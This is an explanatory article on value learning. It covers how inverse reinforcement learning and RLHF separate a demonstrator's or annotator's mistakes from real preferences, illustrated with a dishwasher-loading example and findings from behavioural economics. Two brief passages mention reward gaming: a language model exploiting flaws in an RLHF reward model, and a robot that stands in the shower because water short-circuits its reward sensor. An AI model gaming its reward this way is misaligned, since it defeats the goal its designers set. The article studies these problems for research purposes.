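# Separating a Demonstrator's Mistakes from Their Preferences in Value Learning

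## What does it mean to learn values from people who make mistakes?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour or judgements, so that a machine can act on it. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is not clear how to turn the robot's sensor readings into a score that is high when the egg comes out right. The machine can instead learn from a demonstrator, who performs the task while the machine records, or from an annotator, who compares, rates or labels examples such as chatbot answers. Demonstrators and annotators both make mistakes, and nothing in the recordings or labels distinguishes those mistakes from what people want. Any method that learns from this data therefore needs some rule,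 explicit or implicit, for telling the two apart.

A person might teach a household robot to load a dishwasher by steering its arms through the job every evening for several weeks. Companies already gather training data in much this way. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) described Tau, a company that offers cheap home cleaning by robots that human operators steer remotely, and prices the service with the training data in mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) reported on a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoid robots.

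Suppose a person loading a dishwasher one evening drops a cup. This is a slip, a random mistake that would probably not recur if they picked up the cup again. They stack the bowls so tightly that water cannot reach the insides, because they never learnt a better way. They leave one rack empty because they falsely believe it is broken. They put off cleaning the greasy pan every night and regret it every morning, which is a systematic bias, a mistake that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. They also keep the wooden spoons out of the machine because they like to wash those by hand. We have stipulated that only the choice about the spoons reflects a preference, but for a real person, what makes a choice a mistake is disputed.

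A robot that copies everything the demonstrator does will break a cup now and then, pack the bowls too tightly, ignore a working rack, leave the pan to stand and keep the spoons out of the dishwasher. More recordings would make it imitate the demonstrator more closely, but it would not load dishwashers any better. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, argued more generally, in an essay on inferring goals, that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to mimicry. To do better than the demonstrator, a machine needs a model of the demonstrator's errors, and that model determines which behaviour to discard and, by implication, which to keep.

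Throwing out unusual behavior does not work either. Suppose the robot pools recordings from many households and ignores anything that few of them do. It would ignore the dropped cup and the avoidance of the rack. If most households put their spoons in the machine, it would also ignore the person's choice to keep theirs out, which is the one real preference. It would still learn from two mistakes, the crowded bowls and the postponed pan, because plenty of people do both. Comparing the person only with their own past evenings would remove only the dropped cup.

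### Rewards, policies and ways of learning them

A reward function assigns each situation or outcome a number for how much someone wants it. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, or the probability of each possible action. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Researchers use the term "planner" for the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into their policy. In the dishwasher case, the preference about the spoons is part of the reward function, while the clumsy grip, the belief about the rack and the habit of delay are part of the planner.

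Imitation learning fits a policy to the demonstrations, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from them. In the usual formal set-up, which Steinhardt and Evans describe in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, the learner knows the possible situations, the possible actions and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, but not the reward function. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over candidate reward functions and gives more weight to those under which the observed actions were likely. That calculation needs a planner, because a reward function alone does not determine how likely an action is.

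*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists three cases in which researchers prefer inferring a reward function to copying a policy: when the machine must outperform people, work in new environments, or be interpretable to people. For example, recorded arm movements become useless if a new dishwasher has different racks, but the goal of clean bowls and undamaged spoons still applies. The same paper proves that behaviour alone cannot determine how to split a policy into a planner and a reward function, so inferring the reward function always requires an assumption about how people err.

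Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose between video clips one or two seconds long, which took about an hour of human time. RLHF is now used mainly to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard steps. Developers first train a model on answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with those comparisons. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from where it started, because without the penalty it can exploit flaws in the reward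 model. Human error can enter through both the written answers and the comparisons.

### The noisy-choice formula

Most of this work rests on one model of human error. It treats a person as someone who usually picks the better option and sometimes, at random, a worse one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula of this type covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability of choosing it is

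P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option. For a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the person could have carried out. For a comparison there are only two, and the formula shrinks to

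P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that underlies most reward models. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

Suppose a person prefers glasses on the top rack to glasses on the bottom one, by a reward gap of 1. At β = 1 they put a glass on top with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. At β = 3, when they are more careful, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. A second person who cares three times as much, with a gap of 3, but is as careless as the first was at β = 1, also puts a glass on top with probability 95%. However many glasses an observer watches them load, the observer can't tell the careful person with the mild preference from the careless one with the strong preference. Enough data of this kind would determine the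 product of β and the gap, so the product is identifiable, but neither factor is identifiable on its own.

### When the confusion does harm

For one person whose β never changes, the confusion is mostly harmless, since tripling every reward doesn't change the order of the options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner using the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still recovers the right ordering, although the model is robust to no other kind of error. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for instance, makes the reward weights add up to one and puts the remaining scale into a temperature, the inverse of β.

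If β differs between people and the learner ignores this, steady people appear to care more than erratic ones. A machine that has to weigh one person's wishes against another's will then favour the steadier person. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a separate β for each worker along with the rewards. This requires assuming that all the workers want the same things, because a shared set of rewards provides a common standard for comparing their reliability.

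β can also vary from one comparison to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where one option is much better but the evidence takes effort to find. Both produce votes near 50–50, and a Bradley-Terry fit reads both as a small gap. The error can go as far as reversing a ranking. Let answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, because A's merits are hard to see, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time. Every majority is right. With equally many votes on each pair, however, Bradley-Terry ranks the answers by their total share of wins, and B's 40 plus 88 beats A's 60 plus 60.

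It is less clear how much of this happens in practice. Xing examined 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and rejected the hypothesis that any single set of scores had produced the votes (p = 0.008). But the misfit was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per vote, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. Pooling many people and many questions could also have caused it.

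To separate β from the gap, a researcher needs information besides the choices, such as the reward itself. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people a reward function to pursue and fitted β to their behaviour. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars lay closer to a target angle, so the true gap was known. The estimate corresponding to β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold difference between people doing the same simple task. Response times also helped, averaging 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds at the widest gap. Judging angles is very different from judging chatbot answers, but annotation platforms typically already record response times.

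A designer who has to guess β should guess low, because Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it did much more damage than underestimating it. When a person picks an option whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 27%, which is unremarkable. A learner that assumes β = 3 gives it a probability of 5%, so it shifts its estimate of the rewards much further to account for the choice.

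### What the formula leaves out

In the Boltzmann model, errors are random and become rarer as the reward gap between the options grows. This is partly right, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends the model on the ground that people do make more mistakes when the options are close. But the model doesn't fully fit even slips, since nobody drops a cup because the reward gap between holding and dropping it is small. Christiano and colleagues found that their annotators made some errors however obvious the better clip was, so they assumed a 10% chance of a purely random answer, which caps the predicted chance of choosing the better clip at 95%. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option before randomising among them, which is unrealistic for someone with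 limited knowledge.

The formula fails when the demonstrator has false beliefs. As long as β is not negative, it gives the better of two options at least half the choices, so it can't describe a person who reliably picks the worse one. Suppose the demonstrator wrongly believes the rack is broken and avoids it in twenty loads out of twenty, but would prefer to use it, by a gap of 1, if they knew it worked. At β = 1, the true reward function gives that record a probability of about four in a trillion. A false reward function, in which they dislike the rack by a gap of 3, gives it a probability of 38%. The learner concludes that they dislike the rack, and becomes more certain with every further load. Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, since even random choice would produce twenty avoidances only once in a million. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has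 already closed. A learner that assumes the walker knew it was closed infers that they like walking.

They also worked through a case much like the greasy pan. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and leaves it to the last day. Their learner modeled Alice as rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to the task mattering less to Alice than the effort it would take. When Alice did the work, the estimate only moved back to about where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise. A learner that allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights the present never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

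Annotators have habits of this kind too. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that RLHF typically uses one fixed β for every annotator and every comparison, which treats all error as uniform noise. They describe a well-known experiment in which people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student with a concern for social justice. Most judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. Hiring more annotators would not correct this error, because most of them would make it too.

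*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β. But for wide classes of models, including the Boltzmann model, even a minute error about how a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The greasy pan and the rack are examples of these errors. Because the results concern guarantees, they don't establish how far off the inferred reward typically is. Simulations suggest that this depends on the bias. When Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to simulated people who were short-sighted, the inferred rewards were better than those from a default β, but often much worse than those from a correct model of the bias. For people who overrated the chance of good outcomes, fitting β brought no improvement.

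## What makes a choice a mistake and not a preference?

People who study choice use at least four standards for calling a choice a mistake. A choice may count as a mistake because the person later rejects it (regret) or because it changes with features that should not matter, such as the wording of a question or the order of the options (stability). It may also count as one because it rests on a false belief about a checkable fact (fact) or because other people judge it wrong (agreement). The same choice is often a mistake under one standard but not under another, so a designer who adopts one of them has decided some cases before collecting any data.

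Three of the dishwasher cases show the difference between a mistake and a preference. In the first, the demonstrator believes that a working rack is broken. In the second, they put off the greasy pan every night and regret it every morning. In the third, they like to wash the wooden spoons by hand.

| Standard | Unused rack | Greasy pan | Hand-washed spoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Mistake, once they learn that the rack works | Mistake in the morning, but not at night | Preference |
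| Stability | Preference, since they avoid the rack every time | Mistake, if their answer depends on the hour | Preference |
| Fact | Mistake | Preference, since they know what waiting costs | Preference, unless they wrongly think the machine ruins wood |
| Agreement | Mistake, to anyone who knows that the rack works | Mistake by what others advise, preference by what others do | Mistake, if most people think spoons belong in the machine |

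The stability standard fails to count the rack as a mistake, because behaviour based on a false belief stays stable if the belief never changes. The agreement standard wrongly counts the spoons as a mistake, though they are the one choice we stipulated was a real preference. Even the factual standard can't be applied without knowing why the person acted. Someone who washes wooden spoons by hand for pleasure has made no factual error, but someone who does it only because they think the machine will crack the wood may have made one, and recordings of the two people would look the same.

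### Conflicting choices

Economists met this problem when they tried to work out what makes people better off. They traditionally inferred people's interests from their choices, but this method fails when the choices conflict. Behavioural welfare economics is an attempt to repair it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who received the mug first and then decided at which prices they would sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see how the different procedures could justify doubling the price. By the stability standard something has gone wrong, but the standard doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12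 is too low.

In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Calling the unhealthy choices mistakes caused by hunger means trusting the choices people make when they have just eaten. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin make the opposite judgement about a similar case. They cite a study in which long-term heroin addicts priced a future dose of a substitute drug. The addicts offered less when they were satiated than when they were craving, and Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that the satiated addicts underestimated how strong the craving would be. In both studies, a passing bodily state changed how much people valued the same future good. We can't tell from the choices alone which state to trust,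 so deciding takes a further judgement about people.

### Discarding choices made under misleading conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose leaving many such conflicts unresolved. They distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions," such as the time of the decision or the presence of a default. These are features of the situation that may affect what a person does but that an adviser acting for the person would ignore. Option x ranks above option y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If one person valued a mug at $3.12 in one setting and $7.12 in another, the rule would place its worth somewhere in that range without narrowing it further.

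To get a fuller ranking, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices that people made while misperceiving their options. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, an observer has good reason to trust the choice of x. The evidence for discarding the other choice comes from outside the choices themselves, such as from an eye test, a brain scan, or questions about what the person knew. On this account, a mistake is a choice made under suspect conditions that contradicts the person's choices under sound conditions. They give the example of an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that the traffic comes from the right.

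In 2016 Bernheim explained why the other standards seemed worse. Calling a choice obviously stupid is not objective. Relying on regret favours hindsight over foresight without giving a reason. Defining a mistake as a departure from true preferences is circular, because researchers infer true preferences from the choices they have already judged sound. Bernheim's alternative requires both that the person misunderstood the options and that they would choose differently if they understood them. For example, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, and takes it. Her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking inside both, and she might not, since she might like pears better than apples.

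This gives a practical test for the rack, which is to show the demonstrator that it works and see whether they start using it. If they do, their earlier avoidance was a mistake. If they still leave it empty, they had some other reason.

The test doesn't help with the greasy pan, because the demonstrator already knows everything relevant. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who picks one option a day ahead and the opposite option when the moment comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet interfered, while others trust the later one because a reward is hard to appreciate from a distance. Asking the person which choice should stand doesn't settle it, because they have to answer in advance, so their answer is open to the same doubt as the earlier choice. Asking whether to trust that answer would raise the same problem again. Economists commonly favor the earlier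 choice, and Bernheim wonders whether they do so just because they are successful workaholics who want everyone else to be more like them.

### Inferring a mistake from choices

Kőszegi and Rabin are more optimistic about what choices can show. They start with choices where the person's preferences are obvious, infer the person's beliefs from them, and then use those beliefs to interpret choices where the preferences are less obvious.

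One example is a person betting on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, this person prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The preferred bet pays less on average, and the person turns it down before any flips. If money is worth the same to them however the coin lands, they must now think tails has become more likely. Someone who maximises expected winnings would make this choice only if they put the probability of tails above about 54%. After three tails, the person makes the same choice with heads and tails swapped. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

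Now the prizes are fruit. After three heads, the person prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. A learner that assumed the person's beliefs were correct couldn't explain this choice, since the rejected bet offers more of both fruits at the same odds. A learner that accounts for the fallacy can explain it, because the person expects tails and so is mainly comparing four oranges with five apples, and they like oranges more. They would presumably choose the four oranges if no coin were involved.

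The inference depends on the assumption about money. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that the same bets could come from someone who simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. They prefer to explain the bets as a mistake because that explanation gives general predictions before the choices are made. That is a reasonable way to pick a theory, but it relies on more than the choices themselves, and it is most persuasive for errors about facts. Few people would dispute that the odds on a fair coin stay the same after a run of heads, but there is no comparable fact about how much tonight's rest is worth against tomorrow's scrubbing.

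### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Infante and colleagues object to what they call preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. For example, in some energy markets, competing suppliers sell an identical product under different tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. The tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of what the customer thinks, but there is no similarly independent way to rank an apple against a Mars bar.

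They argue that where no such ranking exists, purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. They know of no psychological theory that supports this picture. They imagine Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then give Joe perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control, but leave his feelings alone. The display would stop affecting his choice only if his reasons settled whether cake or fruit was better. If he cares about both health and pleasure, and nothing determines how much of one is worth how much of the other, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front. Joe could therefore remain as inconsistent as before even after every error was removed.

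The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that observers can identify Joe's preference without imagining an inner agent. In his view, Joe's concern for his health and appearance and his deep regret over his occasional sugar binges show that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that the regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he is looking at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry. But if he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. If asked which of these is his true self, Joe would give an answer that also depended on where he was at the time.

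This answer works well when the regret comes from a change of mood or attention, but less well when it comes from learning something. If Joe regretted the cake because he found out it contained an ingredient that makes him ill, nobody would give his earlier opinion equal weight.

Choices that people reverse after careful reflection are harder to classify. The statistician Leonard Savage, as Infante and colleagues recount, preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability and which Savage defended as the standard of rational choice. He rewrote the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, saw that both choices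 involved the same trade, reversed the second preference, and reported having "corrected an error". Infante and colleagues don't object to the reflection itself, but they dispute that it uncovered the only correct answer, since Savage could have restored consistency by reversing the first preference instead.

That also limits another defence of purification, which drops the inner agent and defines a person's purified preferences as the ones they would have if they were consistent. Joe could become consistent by always taking fruit or by always taking cake. Bernheim's position is easier to defend because it doesn't require people to have true preferences. Bernheim thinks that people probably weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights may vary with the context. Bernheim still counts a choice as a mistake if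 the person misunderstood the options. Where well-informed choices conflict, Bernheim accepts that there may be no answer about which option is better, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

Psychologists had evidence for this view long before the economists' debate. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize, and later priced each bet separately. Students who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

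Lichtenstein interviewed one student who had done this. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded the details:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36 | 35 in 36 |
| Prize | 1,600 points | 400 points |
| Loss otherwise | 150 points | 100 points |
| Times chosen, out of three | 0 | 3 |
| Prices he bid | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

The average payoffs are about 385 points for A and 386 for B, so the bets were almost equally good. The student always chose B but always bid more for A, and he told Lichtenstein that he was satisfied with his bids and his choices.

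He gave the same pattern of answers three times, so these were not slips. Anyone who tested his consistency by repeating one kind of question would have found him very reliable. He had not rejected his answers, and he knew the odds. An outsider who cared only about average winnings would call his bids for A too high, but would not object to his choosing either bet. Still, if he were willing to trade at the prices he named, someone could sell him A for 500 points, swap it for B, which he prefers, and buy B back for 400. He would lose 100 points without playing either bet. That is a good reason for him to change one of his answers, but it doesn't determine which one.

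Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people work out their answers. Bidders start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss. Choosers have no such starting point, so the prize dominates bids but not choices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The 1971 paper adds that "one need not call this behavior irrational".

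Slovic later described people as constructing preferences when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to RLHF. They distinguish constructed preferences, which carry some information about what an annotator cares about, from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no view. One annotator, for instance, rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. By contrast, someone who chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

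The student with the two bets has no single preference for a learner to recover. If the learner gave equal weight to his three choices, which favor B, and his three pairs of bids, which favor A, the noisy-choice formula would fit best with a reward gap of zero. That would describe him as indifferent and answering at random, although he was consistent under each way of asking. If the designer had asked for twice as many bids, the estimate would have favored A. More data would make the estimate more precise but no less dependent on the mix of questions.

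People still have preferences to learn. These two bets were nearly equal in value, and people would presumably favor a bet with both a better chance and a bigger prize under either method. The evidence suggests that only some comparisons have a stable answer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule keeps the comparisons for which every acceptable way of asking gives the same answer.

A machine that has to act may still need a complete ranking. Similarly, a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers, might fit a consistent model to those answers to decide. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and it doesn't imply that the patient held those preferences all along. A designer who fits one reward function to conflicting labels could honestly describe the result as regularisation too.

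### The standards behind the methods

Researchers who rank demonstrations or weight them by skill mostly rely on outside scores, such as the points in a game or an expert's view of which attempt went better. A score makes errors as easy to check as the choice of an overpriced energy tariff, but only if somebody has already decided what counts as success. Modeling a known bias requires a similar decision. A learner that attributes Alice's six days of delay to overweighting the present assumes that her true preferences are the ones she has when she plans ahead.

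Many models of annotator error, including the one in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate how reliable each person is from how often that person's labels match everyone else's. They could therefore count an unusual preference, such as washing spoons by hand, as an error.

Ghafouri and colleagues use stability to separate mistakes from preferences. They recommend repeating and rewording items, and excluding or giving less weight to answers that change when the content gives no basis for a preference. As they acknowledge, these checks can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designer meant something else. The checks would miss the unused rack for the same reason.

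A few methods have annotators review their own earlier labels and judge again. The second verdict deserves more weight if the annotator has learnt something in between, as the demonstrator does when they find that the rack works. If only the time of day or the annotator's mood has changed, there is no general reason to prefer the second verdict to the first.

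## Can behaviour alone show which choices were mistakes?

Every standard for calling a choice a mistake relies on something besides the choice, such as later regret or a checkable fact. Recording more behaviour doesn't remove that need, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't show which choices were mistakes, even to a learner that knows what a person would do in every situation.

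### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann write a person's policy as π, their reward function as R and their planner as p. The learner observes only the policy and searches for a planner and reward function that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

If the learner already knows the person's entire policy, π, it can predict everything the person will do, so further observation is useless. Yet every reward function leads to π under some planner, such as the rule "follow π, whatever the rewards are". That planner produces the same behaviour whether the person wants clean dishes or broken cups, so the behaviour doesn't rule out either.

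Suppose a demonstrator can scrub a greasy pan each evening or leave it until morning, and always leaves it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" readings that would fit this behaviour perfectly. The table adds a more sensible one, in which tonight's scrubbing effort is worth −0.2, a clean pan tomorrow is worth 0.3, and the demonstrator counts tomorrow's benefits at half their value. Scrubbing then seems to them worth 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, although it is really worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

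| Reading | Planner | Reward for leaving the pan | Reward for scrubbing it | What a robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Leaves the pan whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Leave it |
| Reversed | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Scrub it |
| Sensible | Halves the value of tomorrow's benefits | 0 | 0.1 | Scrub it |

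The recordings fit the reversed and greedy readings equally well. The reversed reading assumes the demonstrator wants the opposite of whatever they do, so it is right about the pan only by luck, and a robot following it would also put the demonstrator's wooden spoons in the machine. Under the greedy reading, everything the demonstrator does is what they want, so the robot would protect the spoons but leave the pan dirty.

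Behaviour leaves some doubt about a person's rewards even when the person plans perfectly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Rescaling is harmless, and watching a perfect planner in enough different environments can resolve most of the remaining doubt. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out exactly which reward functions remain possible when the learner knows which of the standard planners it is dealing with. But new environments may not help when the planner is unknown, because someone who always picks the best option behaves the same in every environment as someone with the opposite preferences who always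 picks the worst.

### How much the assumptions matter

When the planner is unknown, a Bayesian learner has to average over the candidates, so the probability of the observed policy under a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over the possible planners. The formula has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour.

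Suppose the learner initially thinks the demonstrator is equally likely to want the pan clean or to prefer resting. Someone who would rather rest always leaves the pan. If the learner assumes that 60% of people who want a clean pan habitually put off the scrubbing, the probability that this demonstrator wants a clean pan is 0.6/1.6, or about 38%. If it assumes that only 5% do, the probability is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. A hundred more evenings of the same behaviour wouldn't change either figure, because both explanations predict it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

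They also ask how badly a machine could do if it made no assumptions. Their answer comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied robots with unreliable reward sensors. "Regret" in this work isn't a feeling. It is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy available. For any policy π that the machine follows,

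max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

There is always some reward function that the machine can't rule out and under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

A single choice between A and B shows where the half comes from. Suppose each option is worth somewhere between 0 and 1. A machine that always takes A loses 1, the most possible, if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If it tosses a coin instead, it loses 0.5 on average, both in that case and when the two values are swapped. Choosing A with any other probability gives a larger average loss in one of those two cases.

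This bound is a worst case, and it holds only if the machine considers every reward function and every distortion possible. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since under those conditions the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. They give the example of a robot that gets maximum reward from standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect a fault and bake cakes instead, but without further information, the reward from cakes could also be due to a fault. Nobody would design a household robot with so few assumptions, but the theorem means that any better guarantee has to come from the possibilities the designer rules out.

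### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he expected this to help. He and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description. The degenerate readings are among the simplest by this measure.

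Applying a planner to a reward function yields a policy, so a program that describes any pair that fits the behaviour needs only a short addition to describe the policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A short addition also turns a description of the policy into a degenerate reading, such as an agent that follows the policy but has no preferences, or one that gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does. These degenerate readings are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

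Negating both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour produces a second explanation that predicts the same behaviour. The negated planner pursues the opposite of whatever rewards it receives, so under the new explanation, the person wants to avoid everything they wanted under the original. If the two minus signs add five bits to the program, a learner that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit gives the reversed explanation 1/32 of the original's weight. No later observation can lower that fraction, because both explanations make identical predictions. In a different programming language, the reversed explanation might be the shorter one.

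The argument is not fully formal here, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone who already knew the sensible reading could invent a language that expresses it as the single character "0" and makes all the others enormously long. Simplicity would then pick out the sensible reading only because the language was designed to favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one that can briefly express a handful of basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both. They rely on intuition to judge what counts as brief enough, and note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Their results about the degenerate and reversed readings follow rigorously if the language qualifies.

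They also claim, but only as a conjecture, that the sensible reading is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible reading has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those buyers has to include such differences, while a degenerate reading such as "follow this policy and want nothing" needs no information about bias. They add that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

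These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. The behaviour is also very complex, so the sensible reading could be complex without being more complex than the behaviour. If human brains produce behaviour by pursuing goals in a biased way, describing the goals and biases might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The degenerate readings would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Even then, simplicity wouldn't be enough to identify the sensible reading, because the reversed reading would still be about as short.

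Other measures of simplicity may not do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains even if simplicity takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because in each degenerate reading one of the two is trivially simple. Rohin Shah, who introduced a repost of Armstrong's essay, noted that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the regularisation used in practical machine learning, which penalises complexity in other ways, though he thought regularisation would probably fail too.

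### The assumptions people share

An obvious reply is that we can usually tell when a friend has made a mistake, and others often agree with us. One reader of Armstrong's essay objected that relationships and markets depend on people reading each other's intentions correctly. Another answered that people can do this mainly because they deal with others who are like them.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about each other's preferences and errors. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For instance, most people assume that nobody wants to drop a cup. This makes the result less discouraging for value learning, because people already have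 assumptions that work fairly well, and a designer could try to write them down.

People could predict each other well even if their assumptions were wrong. An observer who accepted the reversed reading of the greasy pan, for example, would predict every evening correctly. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", we treat something as having beliefs and goals because that helps us predict what it will do. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes this from ascribing preferences to people in order to satisfy them. Good predictions can justify Dennett's stance, but they can't show that an ascribed preference is worth satisfying.

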